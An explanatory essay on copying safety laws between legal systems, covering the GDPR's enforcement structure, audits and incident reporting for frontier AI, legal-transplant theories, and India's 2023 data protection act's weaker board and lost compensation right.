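# What gets lost when safety rules are copied from one legal system to another

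## The parts of a safety law and the ways laws are copied

A legal transplant is a rule or body of law that one legal system takes from another. The Scottish legal scholar Alan Watson introduced the term in the 1970s and argued that most legal change happens through such borrowing. The law that a legislature copies is the source law, and the law it produces is the receiving law. A prominent recent source law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 25 May 2018. Several Asian countries have modelled privacy statutes on it. Legislatures have also begun to borrow from one another when regulating frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

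A copied safety law can match its source almost sentence for sentence and still change nobody's conduct. Much of what makes a safety law effective is outside its text, such as an office with staff and money or a test method that experts trust. Examining the parts of a law separately helps show what a copy has left out.

### The working parts

A safety law typically imposes a duty on somebody and names an event that triggers the duty. It also designates a body to receive information, gives that body powers, and sets a sanction for disobedience. Some safety laws also offer a remedy to the people harmed. The GDPR has all six parts, as shown in its consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

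If an employee of a private hospital group loses an unencrypted laptop full of patient records, the loss is the triggering event. Under Article 33 the group must notify the national data protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the loss, and must give reasons if it is late. The notice must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records it affects, the likely consequences and the steps the group is taking. The group need not report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, but it must still keep a record so that the authority can check that judgement later. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the group to tell the patients as well. The group also has duties before anything goes wrong, such as the Article 35 requirement to write an impact assessment before any processing likely to carry a high risk, including large-scale use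 of health data.

Copied laws most often differ from the original in the authority that receives the notice. An enforcement body is an independent regulator, in the strict sense, if the government does not control its appointments, dismissals, budget or decisions. The GDPR is slightly looser on appointments, since Article 53 allows a government to choose the members if the procedure is transparent. Once appointed, members serve for at least four years and can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Article 52 forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone and requires the state to give the authority its own staff, a separate public budget and enough resources to do its work.

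Article 58 lists what the authority can do in response to the notice. It can order the hospital group to hand over information. It can also carry out a data protection audit and, within the limits of procedural law, enter the group's premises. It can then warn or reprimand the group, order changes by a set date, or ban the processing.

Under Article 83, breaking the rules on breach notices or impact assessments can cost a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling doubles, to €20 million or 4%, for violating people's rights over their data or defying an order of the authority. For a hospital group with a turnover of €5 billion, the percentages set the maximum fine, which is €100 million for a missed notice and €200 million for a defied order. If a receiving law kept the fixed sums but dropped the percentages, large companies could treat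 the fines as a running cost.

A fine punishes the hospital group but does nothing for the patients. Redress is what patients can obtain for themselves, whether a decision on a complaint, a court hearing or compensation. Article 77 lets a patient complain to the authority, and Article 78 lets the patient take the authority to court if it ignores the complaint or gives no news of it for three months. Article 79 separately lets the patient sue the hospital group itself, usually with the option of doing so in the courts of his or her own country. Under Article 82, the group must pay for both material and non-material damage unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. Lawyers call a right to sue under a statute, without waiting for a public authority, a private right of action. This right matters most where the authority is weak, because without it patients would depend entirely on that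 authority.

### Evaluations, incident reports and audits

Laws on frontier AI have the same skeleton, but three of their characteristic duties lean heavily on things that no legislature can enact.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, it might test whether the model can help a novice write working malware, or whether users can talk it out of its refusals. A statute can order developers to run evaluations in one line, but somebody still has to design a method that measures the danger in question, run it with skill, and decide which results should delay a release. For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systematic evaluations of reliability as limited and lacking standardisation. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear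 only in real use, so tests before release would miss them. The GDPR's drafters faced a milder form of this difficulty with impact assessments, and required each authority to publish a list of the kinds of processing that need one. If a country copies a duty to evaluate but has no institution that writes such guidance, each developer will choose its own tests.

Incident reporting is the duty to tell a public body about a dangerous event after it has happened, as the hospital group must. The US state laws on frontier AI call the reportable event a critical safety incident, and each statute defines the term itself. For the duty to work, the developer has to watch its systems closely enough to notice the event. The receiving office needs a form that covers the right facts, and staff who read the reports, understand them and warn others. These supports are weak. *Open Problems in AI Incident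 Governance* (2026), a workshop paper, found no consistency in how organisations define, categorise, monitor, report and analyse AI incidents, and identified the lack of robust monitoring procedures and of reporting templates as the central challenges. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has separate indicators for statutory obligations to report and for the existence of an official reporting channel, so a country could satisfy either without the other.

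A third-party audit is an outside body's check on whether a developer follows the law or its own safety framework, the document in which it publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. An evaluation usually measures a model, but an audit can cover the whole company, including its records, its security and the truth of its claims about its evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) advocates such audits. It concludes that auditors need standards to audit against, expertise, independence from the company and deep access to non-public information, and that someone must oversee them with the power to revoke their accreditation. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance, according to how little the auditor takes on trust. The best current audits reach only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Because the paper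 favors wider auditing, its findings are good evidence that the capacity to carry out such audits is still lacking. The GDPR writes some of these requirements into the statute. Under Article 43, a body can certify companies' data practices only after it has shown independence, expertise and freedom from conflicts of interest. Its accreditation lasts at most five years, and the accrediting authority can withdraw it sooner.

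### How laws travel

A law's rules can spread abroad without any foreign legislature acting. A company that has rebuilt its product to satisfy EU law may find it cheaper to sell that version everywhere than to maintain two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules abroad the Brussels effect. It is called de facto when companiesospread the rules this way, and de jure when other states enact similar laws. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) gives examples of both from the GDPR: Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets, and the regulation inspired Brazil's data protection law of 2020 and California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018.

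Companies can voluntarily extend some of a law's protections to other countries, but only a legislature can make them enforceable there. When a company voluntarily follows the GDPR outside the EU, its users there may get the same privacy settings as Europeans, but they have no authority to complain to and no right to compensation under the GDPR, and the company can withdraw the settings when it likes.

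Legislatures copy foreign laws for several reasons, often because they expect a law to suit their own aims. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) borrows a distinction from political science between learning, which means adopting a rule after it has proved successful elsewhere, and imitation, which means adopting it before anyone knows how well it works. Because AI regulation is so new, much of the copying is bound to be imitation, and legislatures that imitate have little to guide them except the law's text.

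Trade also creates pressure to copy rules. Companies that already pay to comply with EU rules have a motive to lobby for the same rules at home, so that local competitors have to pay too. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this was plausible but found little evidence of it. The heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft have called for an American law like the GDPR, but the only clear case they found of such lobbying succeeding concerned an environmental management standard. The EU can also spread its rules by attaching conditions to trade agreements and treaties, or by working through international standards bodies, where it has long had influence.

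For data protection, the EU has a stronger instrument, the adequacy decision. This is a finding by the European Commission, under Article 45 of the GDPR, that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for data to flow there without further safeguards. The Commission proposes the decision and adopts it after an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which includes the national authorities, and a vote of approval by representatives of the member states. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page lists Argentina, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea among the countries recognised as adequate. Besides a country's laws, Article 45 requires the Commission to consider the "existence and effective functioning" of an independent supervisory authority with adequate enforcement powers, and whether people have effective redress before officials and courts. The Commission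 must review each decision at least every four years and can suspend or repeal it. A government that wants an adequacy decision therefore has a reason to copy the regulator along with the rules. Japan set up its data protection commission, and South Korea strengthened its own, before the EU recognised either country.

Two states that face the same problem may adopt similar laws independently, so resemblance alone does not prove that a law was copied by any of these routes. Siegmann and Anderljung count a foreign law as a Brussels effect only if the EU's actions helped to cause it. The order of enactment is some evidence of causation, and a traceable path, such as a drafter who cites the EU text, is better evidence. Crum expects influence over AI law in particular to run in several directions, with regulators watching one another and copying selectively.

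### Text, capacity and use

To see how to check a copied rule, suppose a country enacts this one: the owner of any lift that drops or traps a passenger must report the incident to the Lift Safety Office within 72 hours or pay a fine. A neighbouring country then copies the rule word for word.

The copy is perfect as text, provided that the rule is in force and no later clause exempts, say, lifts in government buildings. Capacity means that the neighbour has a Lift Safety Office, and that the office has inspectors, a reporting form and an agreed definition of how long a passenger must be stuck to count as trapped. Use means that people have applied the rule: owners have sent reports, inspectors have followed them up, and the office has fined an owner who failed to report. A hollow rule is present in the text but lacks the capacity or use needed to change anyone's conduct.

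Use is the hardest level to judge. If the office receives no reports in its second year, the lifts may have run perfectly, or the owners may never have heard of the duty. Hospital admissions and newspaper stories about lift accidents would help to show which is true. An absence of fines is also weak evidence that a law is not being used when the law is only a few months old, or when owners repair their lifts because they fear a fine. Some laws require regulators to publish evidence of use. Article 59 of the GDPR, for example, obliges every authority to publish an annual report on its activities, which may list the types of infringement notified to it and the measures it took. Use is harder to check when the receiving law has no such clause.

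Not every difference between source and copy is a loss. Part of the source law may be missing from the copy because something local already serves the same purpose. If the neighbour's lift statute gives injured passengers no right to compensation, they may be able to sue under the general law of accidents and lose nothing. The GDPR allows this kind of substitution. Some legal systems do not let an authority impose fines, so Article 83(9) permits the authority to start the case and a court to impose the fine, as long as the effect is equivalent. Establishing whether a local substitute is equivalent takes evidence. For example, a general right to sue is a poor replacement for a free complaint to a regulator if suing costs more than any likely award.

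A copy can also lose only what the source law contained when it was copied. It cannot lose a right to sue that the source never granted, or a provision that the source acquired later. The GDPR is being revised. In October 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want each country to run its own entry point for incident reports, whereas the Commission had proposed a single one for the whole EU. Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only once Parliament has settled its own position. Until the EU adopts a change, the fair comparison for any copy is the text in force when the copy was made.

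## What research on legal transplants has found

Comparative lawyers have argued since the 1970s over whether a rule copied from one country to another can have the same effect. Most of their examples come from contracts, marriage, courts and trade unions rather than safety regulation, but their theories also apply to copied safety laws because each gives a different reason why a copy might fail.

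### Borrowing as the normal source of law

*Legal Transplants* (Watson, 1993), first published in 1974, starts from the paradox that peoples kept taking their law from one another even though scholars had long described law as the spirit of a people. The book traces ancient Near Eastern rules about a goring ox, the arrival of Roman law in Scotland and of English law in New Zealand, and the influence of the Bible and English law on early Massachusetts statutes. Watson concluded that a society's laws do not usually grow out of that society.

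Roman law is the best evidence for this view. Mousourakis (2013), in *Legal Transplants and Legal Development*, notes that Catholic, Calvinist and Lutheran countries all adopted it, as did farming regions, trading cities and, later, industrialising countries. Many of its rules were out of date by the time they were adopted, but lawyers thought it superior as a system, and medieval Europe had few developed legal systems that could compete with it. The same body of rules could hardly have served such different societies for centuries if law had to fit its society closely.

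Watson explained borrowing largely by the habits of lawyers. Judges and drafters need authority for a rule, and taking the rule from a respected foreign code provides that authority and saves them the work of inventing their own. Chance and mistakes also play a part. Watson accepted that law can develop without borrowing. Roman law went through one of its great periods in the late Republic and took little from the Greeks, even though Greek culture was transforming Rome at the time.

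Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, accepted that modern law is no longer closely tied to national cultures and that lawyers prefer to borrow rules. But he argued that they usually borrow in response to pressure from outside the law, so an account that omits economics and politics misses why a rule was copied. The evidence on transplants is also mostly about how far rules spread and how long they last, and a rule can stay in a code for centuries without changing what anyone does. Watson himself held that a borrowed rule would not operate exactly as it had in its original system. His thesis concerns the text of rules, not whether the borrowing system can apply them or does, so it could hold even if many borrowed rules had no practical effect.

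### Political power as the obstacle

Otto Kahn-Freund, a German-British comparative lawyer, used the same metaphor in print a few months before Watson's book came out, according to the German study *Rechtstransplantate als Instrument der Rechtsreform und Transformation*. In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974), he asked when a legislator can safely use a foreign model. He compared moving a carburettor from one car to another, which only requires fitting it properly, with transplanting a kidney, which the body may reject. He placed legal rules along a line between these extremes, with a shipowner's liability near the carburettor and the organisation of courts and parliaments near the kidney.

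The French philosopher Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that one nation's laws could suit another only by great coincidence, because they depended on climate, soil, religion and customs. Kahn-Freund thought that industry, cities and mass media had weakened most of these obstacles, while politics had become a larger one. He pointed to the sharp divide between dictatorships and democracies, the different jobs that presidential and parliamentary systems gave courts and ministers, and the share in making law that organised groups such as businesses, unions and churches had gained. He therefore thought a legislator should ask how far a foreign rule owes its existence to a distribution of power that the home country does not share.

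Divorce law supports Kahn-Freund's argument. On Montesquieu's account, it should rarely transfer between countries, yet England took even details of its 1969 reform from Australia and New Zealand. Ireland, much closer to England, kept a constitutional ban on divorce, which Kahn-Freund attributed to the political power of the Catholic hierarchy. Irish voters removed the ban in 1995, so a country may adopt a rule that it could not have adopted a generation earlier. Rules on court procedure met resistance from the legal profession. Liberals in nineteenth-century France and Germany introduced the English jury, but the profession hated it, and both countries later replaced it with panels on which judges and lay people sit together.

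Kahn-Freund's longest example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971, which drew on American, German and Australian law. He called its protection against unfair dismissal "diluted". Under German and American law, employers could be ordered to give workers their jobs back, which was the strongest remedy, but a British tribunal could award only compensation, up to a maximum. Kahn-Freund blamed an old doctrine of the English courts, which would not force anyone to carry out a contract of employment.

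He expected the Act's rules on unions and collective bargaining to fail outright. An American collective agreement was generally a formal written contract for a single plant, whereas British bargaining was continuous and relied on unwritten custom. A commission in the United States could decide which union an employer had to recognise, but he argued that in Britain this was a policy decision for which ministers should answer to Parliament. Parliament repealed the Act later in 1974 but kept the protection against unfair dismissal, as his theory would imply. But this is only one case, and parts of the Act were already failing when he chose it.

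Watson answered in 1976 that law reformers look abroad for ideas and can borrow successfully without knowing anything about the foreign country's politics. Some cases in Kahn-Freund's own article also fit his theory poorly. Many countries on the Continent adopted the model of the French Conseil d'État, which reviews the legality of government decisions, even though such a body limits those in power. Kahn-Freund wrote that institutions can move under favourable conditions, but he didn't explain how to recognise those conditions beforehand. This risks making the theory circular, because a reader could take any failure as proof that somebody powerful had objected. A fair test has to identify who stands to lose from a rule before looking at what happened to it.

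### What happens to meaning

Legrand (1997), in *The Impossibility of ‘Legal Transplants’*, argued that rules cannot move from one legal system to another. In his view, a rule consists of words and the meaning a legal community gives them, and only the words can cross a border. He compared the German word *Brot* with the French *pain*, which both translate as "bread" but do not mean the same thing to the people who use them. If a statute requires a regulator to act "independently", for instance, officials in one country may take this to mean that they must refuse a minister's telephone call, while officials in another may think they need only sign their own letters.

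Mousourakis accepts that judges and officials in two countries may read the same statute differently, that custom may outweigh legislation in one of them, and that social rules may stop people from bringing a claim the law allows. He still thinks the argument that legal transplants are impossible exaggerates cultural differences and contradicts history. Teubner likewise asked how Legrand would account for the many legal institutions that have moved quickly and smoothly between Western countries.

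Watson replied that a rule's meaning also varies within a single country. A ban on possessing cocaine means different things to a petty dealer, a recreational user and the neighbours, yet nobody concludes that the country has several different laws. He suspected that he and Legrand were using "transplant" in different senses, and this seems right. Watson counted a rule as transplanted once another country had copied it, while Legrand also required its meaning to carry over. For safety laws, Legrand's point is strongest where the text uses open terms such as "appropriate" or "severe", and weakest where it specifies a number.

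Teubner thought the transplant metaphor misleading, since it suggests that the host legal system either accepts or rejects a rule that stays the same. He called the imported rule an irritant because it disturbs existing law and the social and economic arrangements connected with it. As people respond, both the rule and its surroundings change in ways nobody planned.

Teubner's example was good faith. British courts had rejected a duty on negotiating parties to act in good faith as "unworkable in practice", but a 1993 EU directive brought the words into British consumer law. He predicted that the directive, though meant to unify European contract law, would produce new differences. He expected British law neither to simply reject good faith nor to copy Continental practice, because Britain's economic culture differed too much from the Continental one. The idea later spread beyond consumer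 law. In *Yam Seng v International Trade Corporation*, a 2013 dispute over a distribution contract, an English High Court judge implied a duty of good faith and pointed to EU legislation as one sign of where the law was heading.

This theory is hard to test because it fits almost any outcome except no change at all. It also depends on someone applying the copied rule. In Thailand, which took the idea of corporate criminal liability from English law, Supreme Court decisions drove the change. A copied rule may not irritate the legal system if it never reaches a court or an active regulator.

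### Measuring the transplant effect

Historical examples cannot show how often copied law works badly. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, looked for a pattern across 49 non-socialist countries. They argued that people use law only if it makes sense to them. If few people use it, few will demand good courts, and lawyers will have little reason to improve the rules. In early twentieth-century China, for example, many firms adopted the foreign label "limited liability company" but remained unincorporated family businesses.

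Berkowitz and colleagues classed ten countries, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, as origins, because their legal orders developed mainly at home. The other 39 received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century. The researchers counted a receiving country as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or at least made an informed choice among models, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Eleven countries qualified, including Japan, whose drafters worked first from French and then from German models and left room for local custom, and Australia, whose English settlers brought the law they already knew. The researchers classed the remaining 28, including India, Indonesia and South Korea, as unreceptive.

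They wanted to explain "legality", meaning the effectiveness of legal institutions. They took survey scores from 1980 to 1995 for the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, and low risks of expropriation and of contract repudiation, each on a scale from zero to ten. They combined the five scores using principal components analysis, which weights several measures so that a single index captures as much of their variation as possible. The index captured 84.6% of the variation and ranges from 8.5 to 21.9, with a standard deviation of 4.32.

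A regression then gave this equation, in which each term applies only to countries that fit the description:

legality = 16.73 − 3.02 (unreceptive) − 2.06 (French legal family) + 4.27 (OECD member)

The equation predicts a legality score of 21.0 for Japan, a receptive country with German-style law and a member of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. It predicts 13.7 for South Korea, which had not yet joined the OECD, and 11.7 for Indonesia, whose French-family law came through the Netherlands. An unreceptive transplant is associated with legality 0.7 of a standard deviation lower, compared with about 0.5 for French law. The authors detected no shortfall in receptive countries relative to the countries where the law originated. The equation accounts for 74% of the variation in legality.

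The way a country received its law affected income only through legality. Colombia's gross national product was $1,400 per head in 1994, and the estimates imply that it would have been about $3,785 if the transplant had been receptive.

The written law showed no such gap. On an index of statutory shareholder rights, origin and transplant countries both averaged 3.00. On creditor rights, unreceptive countries averaged 2.58, against 1.91 for receptive ones and 2.00 for origins, though chance could explain these differences. The countries with the weakest institutions therefore had about as much protection on paper as the others, as one would expect if it is easier to copy a law's text than to bring the law into use.

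The transplant effect persisted when Berkowitz and colleagues reclassified disputed cases such as Mexico, Spain and the United States, and when they replaced the survey scores with others from 1997 and 1998. With the newer scores, the effect grew to 0.87 of a standard deviation.

Even so, these regressions cannot establish causation. The legality index has a correlation of 0.91 with income per head. Surveys may partly reflect wealth, and rich countries can afford better courts. OECD membership also has a larger coefficient than the transplant effect, and the two overlap heavily. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries were members, compared with 18 of the other 21. Berkowitz and colleagues noticed the overlap and report that their results hold in a less restrictive model, but with only 49 countries it is hard to separate the two influences. Many of the 49 also shared a coloniser, so they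 are not independent observations.

The way the study classified countries raises more doubt. Seven of the eleven receptive countries qualified by familiarity, and all seven either lie in western Europe or took in large numbers of European settlers, who brought money, schools and political habits as well as law. Only Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan qualified by adaptation alone, so the study gives little support to the advice that a country should adapt what it copies. Researchers who judge whether a nineteenth-century code was a thoughtful adaptation also know how the country turned out, which may bias their judgment. Finally, the study compares whole legal systems, and a single statute might do better or worse than the system around it. An unreceptive start also did not prevent South Korea from joining the OECD in 1996.

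### Form without function

The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" to explain why a government would want a law that it cannot or will not use. The term means adopting an institution's outward form without its function, and it comes from biology, where a harmless snake may escape predators because it has the coloured bands of a venomous one. A government can likewise benefit from an anti-corruption commission that resembles a successful foreign one. Donors and investors see the statute and the new office at once, but they need years and local knowledge to learn whether the commission catches anyone. If they give approval and money for the appearance alone, the government faces less pressure to make the commission work.

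The idea comes from the sociology of organisations. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt the structures that people around them consider proper, whether or not those structures help with the work. To keep the work going, they separate formal policy from daily practice, which sociologists call decoupling. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell added in 1983 that organisations become alike through coercion, imitation under uncertainty and the shared norms of professionals. Copying untested AI laws is mostly imitation in this sense, while the prospect of an adequacy decision works more like coercion.

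Mimicry is not always deliberate deceit and may not last. Even when a government founds a commission for show, the commission's staff and the public can use it to demand more. A new institution can also look like a fake one, because both have few results.

Researchers have begun to raise similar concerns about AI law. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that critics of the Brussels effect expect EU-style rules to fit badly in developing countries, where social norms, economies and capacity for enforcement differ. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy shares some wording with the EU AI Act, but it sorts risks differently and includes environmental harm and threats to African values. That looks like the adaptation that Berkowitz and colleagues favour. A Nigerian bill that passed its second reading in December 2024 provides for risk assessment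 but, unlike the EU act, sets no levels of risk. Okolo and Raji also find that it lacks technical specifications. The strategy is not binding and the bill had not become law, so both comparisons cover only the texts, not their effects. *Why Legal Transplants?*, a review article, finds a similar weakness in transplant research as a whole. It calls the field's treatment of power "anemic" and urges scholars to measure the social forces involved.

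### What each theory expects a copy to lose

The theories disagree about what would be lost when a country copies its neighbour's law on lift accidents. If Watson is right, drafters copy what they can read, so the duty to report, the 72-hour deadline and the fine would be copied intact. The copy would lack whatever the foreign statute book never contained, such as trained inspectors and the working habits of the Lift Safety Office. Working institutions would be lost first, through inattention, even if nobody wanted to remove them.

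Under Kahn-Freund's theory, the parts of a rule that threaten those in power are lost first. For example, the government keeps the duty on private owners but reserves the right to dismiss the head of the office, exempts public buildings, or gives injured passengers no way to sue. These losses are often visible in the text of the copied rule.

If Legrand is right, the rule's meaning is lost first. The office could have staff and work hard, but its inspectors would count a passenger as trapped only after six hours. Teubner's theory doesn't single out any part of the law. It suggests looking for side effects, such as owners who shut their lifts down rather than report them, or insurers who start to base premiums on the reports.

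The transplant effect implies that when nobody adapts a copied rule or explains it to the people it governs, the first thing lost is its use, so owners send no reports and passengers don't ask for any. In isomorphic mimicry, the copy keeps everything a foreign visitor would notice, including the office and its annual report, but loses the inspections.

An idle regulator is weak evidence for any one of these theories, because several of them predict it. The cost of whatever is missing helps to distinguish them. A clause protecting the head of a regulator from dismissal costs almost nothing to write. If drafters copied the surrounding articles but omitted that one, lack of money cannot be the reason, and political power becomes a more likely explanation. A testing laboratory is expensive and threatens few people in government, so its absence points to a lack of capacity. If a government set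 up a strong regulator over itself without outside pressure, that would count against Kahn-Freund's theory.

Mimicry can be tested by looking at the parts of a law that outsiders check, since a copy made for show should be most faithful there. An adequacy decision depends partly on how the regulator functions, so countries seeking one should have less to gain from appearances than countries that copied the GDPR for other reasons. Legrand's theory is the hardest to test, because testing it requires a case in which officials have the same words, enough staff and no political interference, and still apply the rule differently. Young laws seldom have a long enough record of decisions to show that.

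## India's data protection board and the lost right to compensation

India took six years to write its data protection law and published drafts along the way. Several clauses that were in the source law but are missing from India's had appeared in the government's own earlier bill, so the drafters did not simply overlook them, as can happen when a law is copied.

The Supreme Court created much of the pressure for a data protection law. In August 2017 nine judges held that the constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right, in a case that began with a challenge to Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. A month earlier the government had set up a committee under a retired judge, B. N. Srikrishna, to propose a law, and it delivered a draft bill in July 2018.

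### From the 2018 draft to the 2023 Act

The Srikrishna draft followed the GDPR closely on enforcement. PRS Legislative Research's *The Personal Data Protection (Draft) Bill, 2018*, a briefing by a Delhi institute that serves members of parliament, describes a Data Protection Authority with a chairperson and six members, who needed at least ten years' knowledge of the field. The Authority could write regulations, supervise companies, bring enforcement actions and hear complaints. A separate wing of specialist adjudicators would impose penalties and award compensation. DSCI's *Personal Data Protection Bill 2018 Highlights*, a summary by an Indian industry body, places the right to compensation in section 75, which covered harm from any violation of the law. Fines could reach 2% or 4% of worldwide turnover, the same percentages as in the GDPR.

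The draft exempted security agencies from most of its duties, but only under a law, and the agencies still had to process data fairly and keep it secure. Firstpost noted that the same requirements applied to the exemption for investigating crime.

The bill that the government introduced in December 2019 kept the Authority and, in clause 64, the right to compensation. It defined harm broadly enough to include mental injury, identity theft and surveillance that a person could not reasonably expect. But it gave ministers more control. Under the 2018 draft, a senior judge would have headed the committee that selected the Authority's members. The 2019 bill removed the judge, and a commentary in The Wire, *What the JPC Report on the Data Protection Bill Gets Right*, objected that only members of the executive remained. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, found that the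 bill also moved some of the Authority's powers to the government, including the power to decide which social media companies should carry extra duties. The government would now need only a written order with reasons to exempt security agencies, subject to safeguards that it would prescribe itself.

A joint committee of parliament reported on the bill in December 2021. It wanted to keep the provisions on harm and added the Attorney General and an independent expert to the selection committee. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022 and published a new draft that November. The new draft replaced the Authority with a Data Protection Board and contained no right to compensation. The *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, which Parliament passed the following August, kept the Board and also left out the right to compensation.

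The exemption for security agencies became wider again. Under section 17 of the Act, the central government can issue a notification exempting any state body's data processing from the whole Act, on grounds such as security or public order. The exemption also covers the central government's own processing of data it receives from that body. The section does not require the exemption to be necessary or proportionate. PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* warned that an agency could use the exemption to build complete profiles of citizens. It contrasted this with British law, under which intelligence agencies need a warrant approved by a judicial commissioner before they process personal datasets in bulk.

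The right to compensation had survived an expert committee, a government bill and a parliamentary inquiry before the government dropped it. The government therefore knew what it was removing, and inattention, the cause that Watson's theory would suggest, cannot explain the deletion. Kahn-Freund's theory better explains the changes to the regulator and the exemptions, where each revision favoured the people in charge of the drafting. It fits compensation less well, because private companies gained from the deletion at least as much as ministries did. The drafts do not show why the government removed the right.

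Some of the revisions improved the law. Under the 2018 draft, people could complain only if a violation had harmed them or was likely to, and a company had to report a leak only if it judged harm likely. The Act drops both conditions and requires companies to report every leak to the Board and to each person affected. The 2018 draft also let the Authority's recovery officers arrest and detain people who did not pay, apparently without a court order, a power the Board does not have.

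### The Data Protection Board

The central government appoints the Board's chairperson and members. Under the government's Digital Personal Data Protection Rules of November 2025, a committee recommends candidates for chairperson. According to Storyboard18's *Cabinet Secretary to head Search panel for India's new data protection board*, the Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, heads the committee. Its other members are the top officials of the legal affairs department and the IT ministry and two outside experts, so serving officials hold three of the five seats.

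Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. The GDPR requires terms of at least four years, and PRS Legislative Research found that members serve five years at India's Competition Commission and three at its telecom regulator. Lack of money does not explain the board's shorter term. PRS also cited a 2019 judgment on tribunals in which the Supreme Court observed that short terms with reappointment increase the executive's influence. A member who hopes for a second term has a reason to avoid fining a ministry during the first.

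The government can dismiss a member for insolvency, incapacity, a conflict of interest, certain criminal convictions, or an abuse of position that makes keeping the member harmful to the public interest. The member has a right to be heard first, but the government decides. The Board also needs the government's approval to appoint staff, and the Act guarantees it no separate budget. Section 28 requires the Board to "function as an independent body", and ministers have no general power to dictate its decisions. However, the Board does not meet the strict definition of an independent regulator on appointments, dismissals or budget.

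Under Section 27, the triggers for an inquiry include a company's report of a leak, a complaint from an affected person, a reference from the central or a state government, and a court's direction. The Board cannot open an inquiry on its own initiative. If a newspaper revealed that an app had been selling its users' locations, the Board would have to wait for a user to complain or a government to refer the matter. This makes the Board weakest against secret misuse, because the people affected don't know they should complain.

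During an inquiry, the Board has a civil court's powers to summon witnesses, take evidence on oath and inspect documents. It may not close off premises or seize equipment if that would disrupt somebody's daily work. It can issue binding directions or accept a voluntary undertaking from the company, which ends the proceedings on the matters covered unless the company breaks it.

The Authority proposed in the 2018 draft could have written its own regulations, but the Board cannot make rules. Section 40 gives that power to the central government, even over how the Board authenticates its own orders. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) describes the order the government issued in 2026 when companies needed guidance on data audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities.

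The Board can impose a fine only if it finds a breach "significant". The maximum is 2.5 billion rupees for failing to take reasonable security measures, 2 billion for failing to report a leak, and 500 million for breaches with no specific maximum. These are fixed sums, whereas the 2018 draft set the maximum for failing to report a leak promptly at 50 million rupees or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion rupees, the older formula gives 20 billion, ten times the present maximum. The Act's maximum is higher than the draft's only for companies with a turnover below 100 billion rupees, so large companies gained most from the change. The government can raise the maximums, but only to twice their original level.

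All fines go into the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's general account. A company or complainant who disagrees with the Board has 60 days to appeal to the telecom disputes tribunal, which should try to decide within six months. The tribunal's decision can be appealed to the Supreme Court.

### What the victim of a leak could recover

Suppose a private lender leaves its customer files on an unprotected server. A thief finds the bank details and passwords of a borrower named Asha and takes 300,000 rupees from her account. She also spends two anxious months dealing with her bank and the police.

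If the GDPR governed the case, Asha could sue the lender. O'Dell's *Exploring damages for breach of the GDPR* describes the right to sue for damages as one way the regulation gives people back control of their data. She would have to prove that the lender broke the regulation and that the breach caused her loss, which could be difficult if other companies had leaked the same details. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the company must prove its security measures were appropriate, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. Asha could therefore claim for her anxiety as well as the 300,000 rupees. A complaint to the data protection authority would not bring her any money, because European authorities fine companies and leave damages to the courts.

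The existing Indian remedy is narrower. Section 43A of the Information Technology Act, 2000 makes a company pay compensation if it handles sensitive personal data, such as passwords or financial details, and causes someone a wrongful loss by neglecting reasonable security practices. Asha would take her claim to an adjudicating officer, who hears cases worth up to 50 million rupees, and would have to prove the lender's negligence. She could recover the stolen money but probably nothing for anxiety alone, because "wrongful loss" in Indian law usually means loss of property. If a government department had leaked her file, she could not use Section 43A, because it covers only companies and similar bodies.

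The 2023 Act repeals Section 43A from 13 May 2027. It is unclear how much the section helped people in practice. Economic Laws Practice (2026), an Indian law firm that criticises the repeal, cites no award made under the section.

After that date Asha would first have to complain to the lender, since the Act requires people to exhaust a company's own grievance procedure before they approach the Board. If the lender's answer did not satisfy her, she could go to the Board, which could close the case for lack of evidence, accept an undertaking from the lender to improve its security, or hold a full inquiry and impose the maximum fine of 2.5 billion rupees, more than 8,000 times what she lost. She would receive nothing from any of these outcomes. If the Board considered her complaint false or frivolous, it could order her to pay costs.

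The Act leaves her one way to get money through the Board. Under section 31, the Board may send the parties to mediation, where the lender could agree to repay her but could also refuse to offer anything. Economic Laws Practice points out that the Act sets no deadlines for mediation, no qualifications for mediators and no rules for enforcing a settlement.

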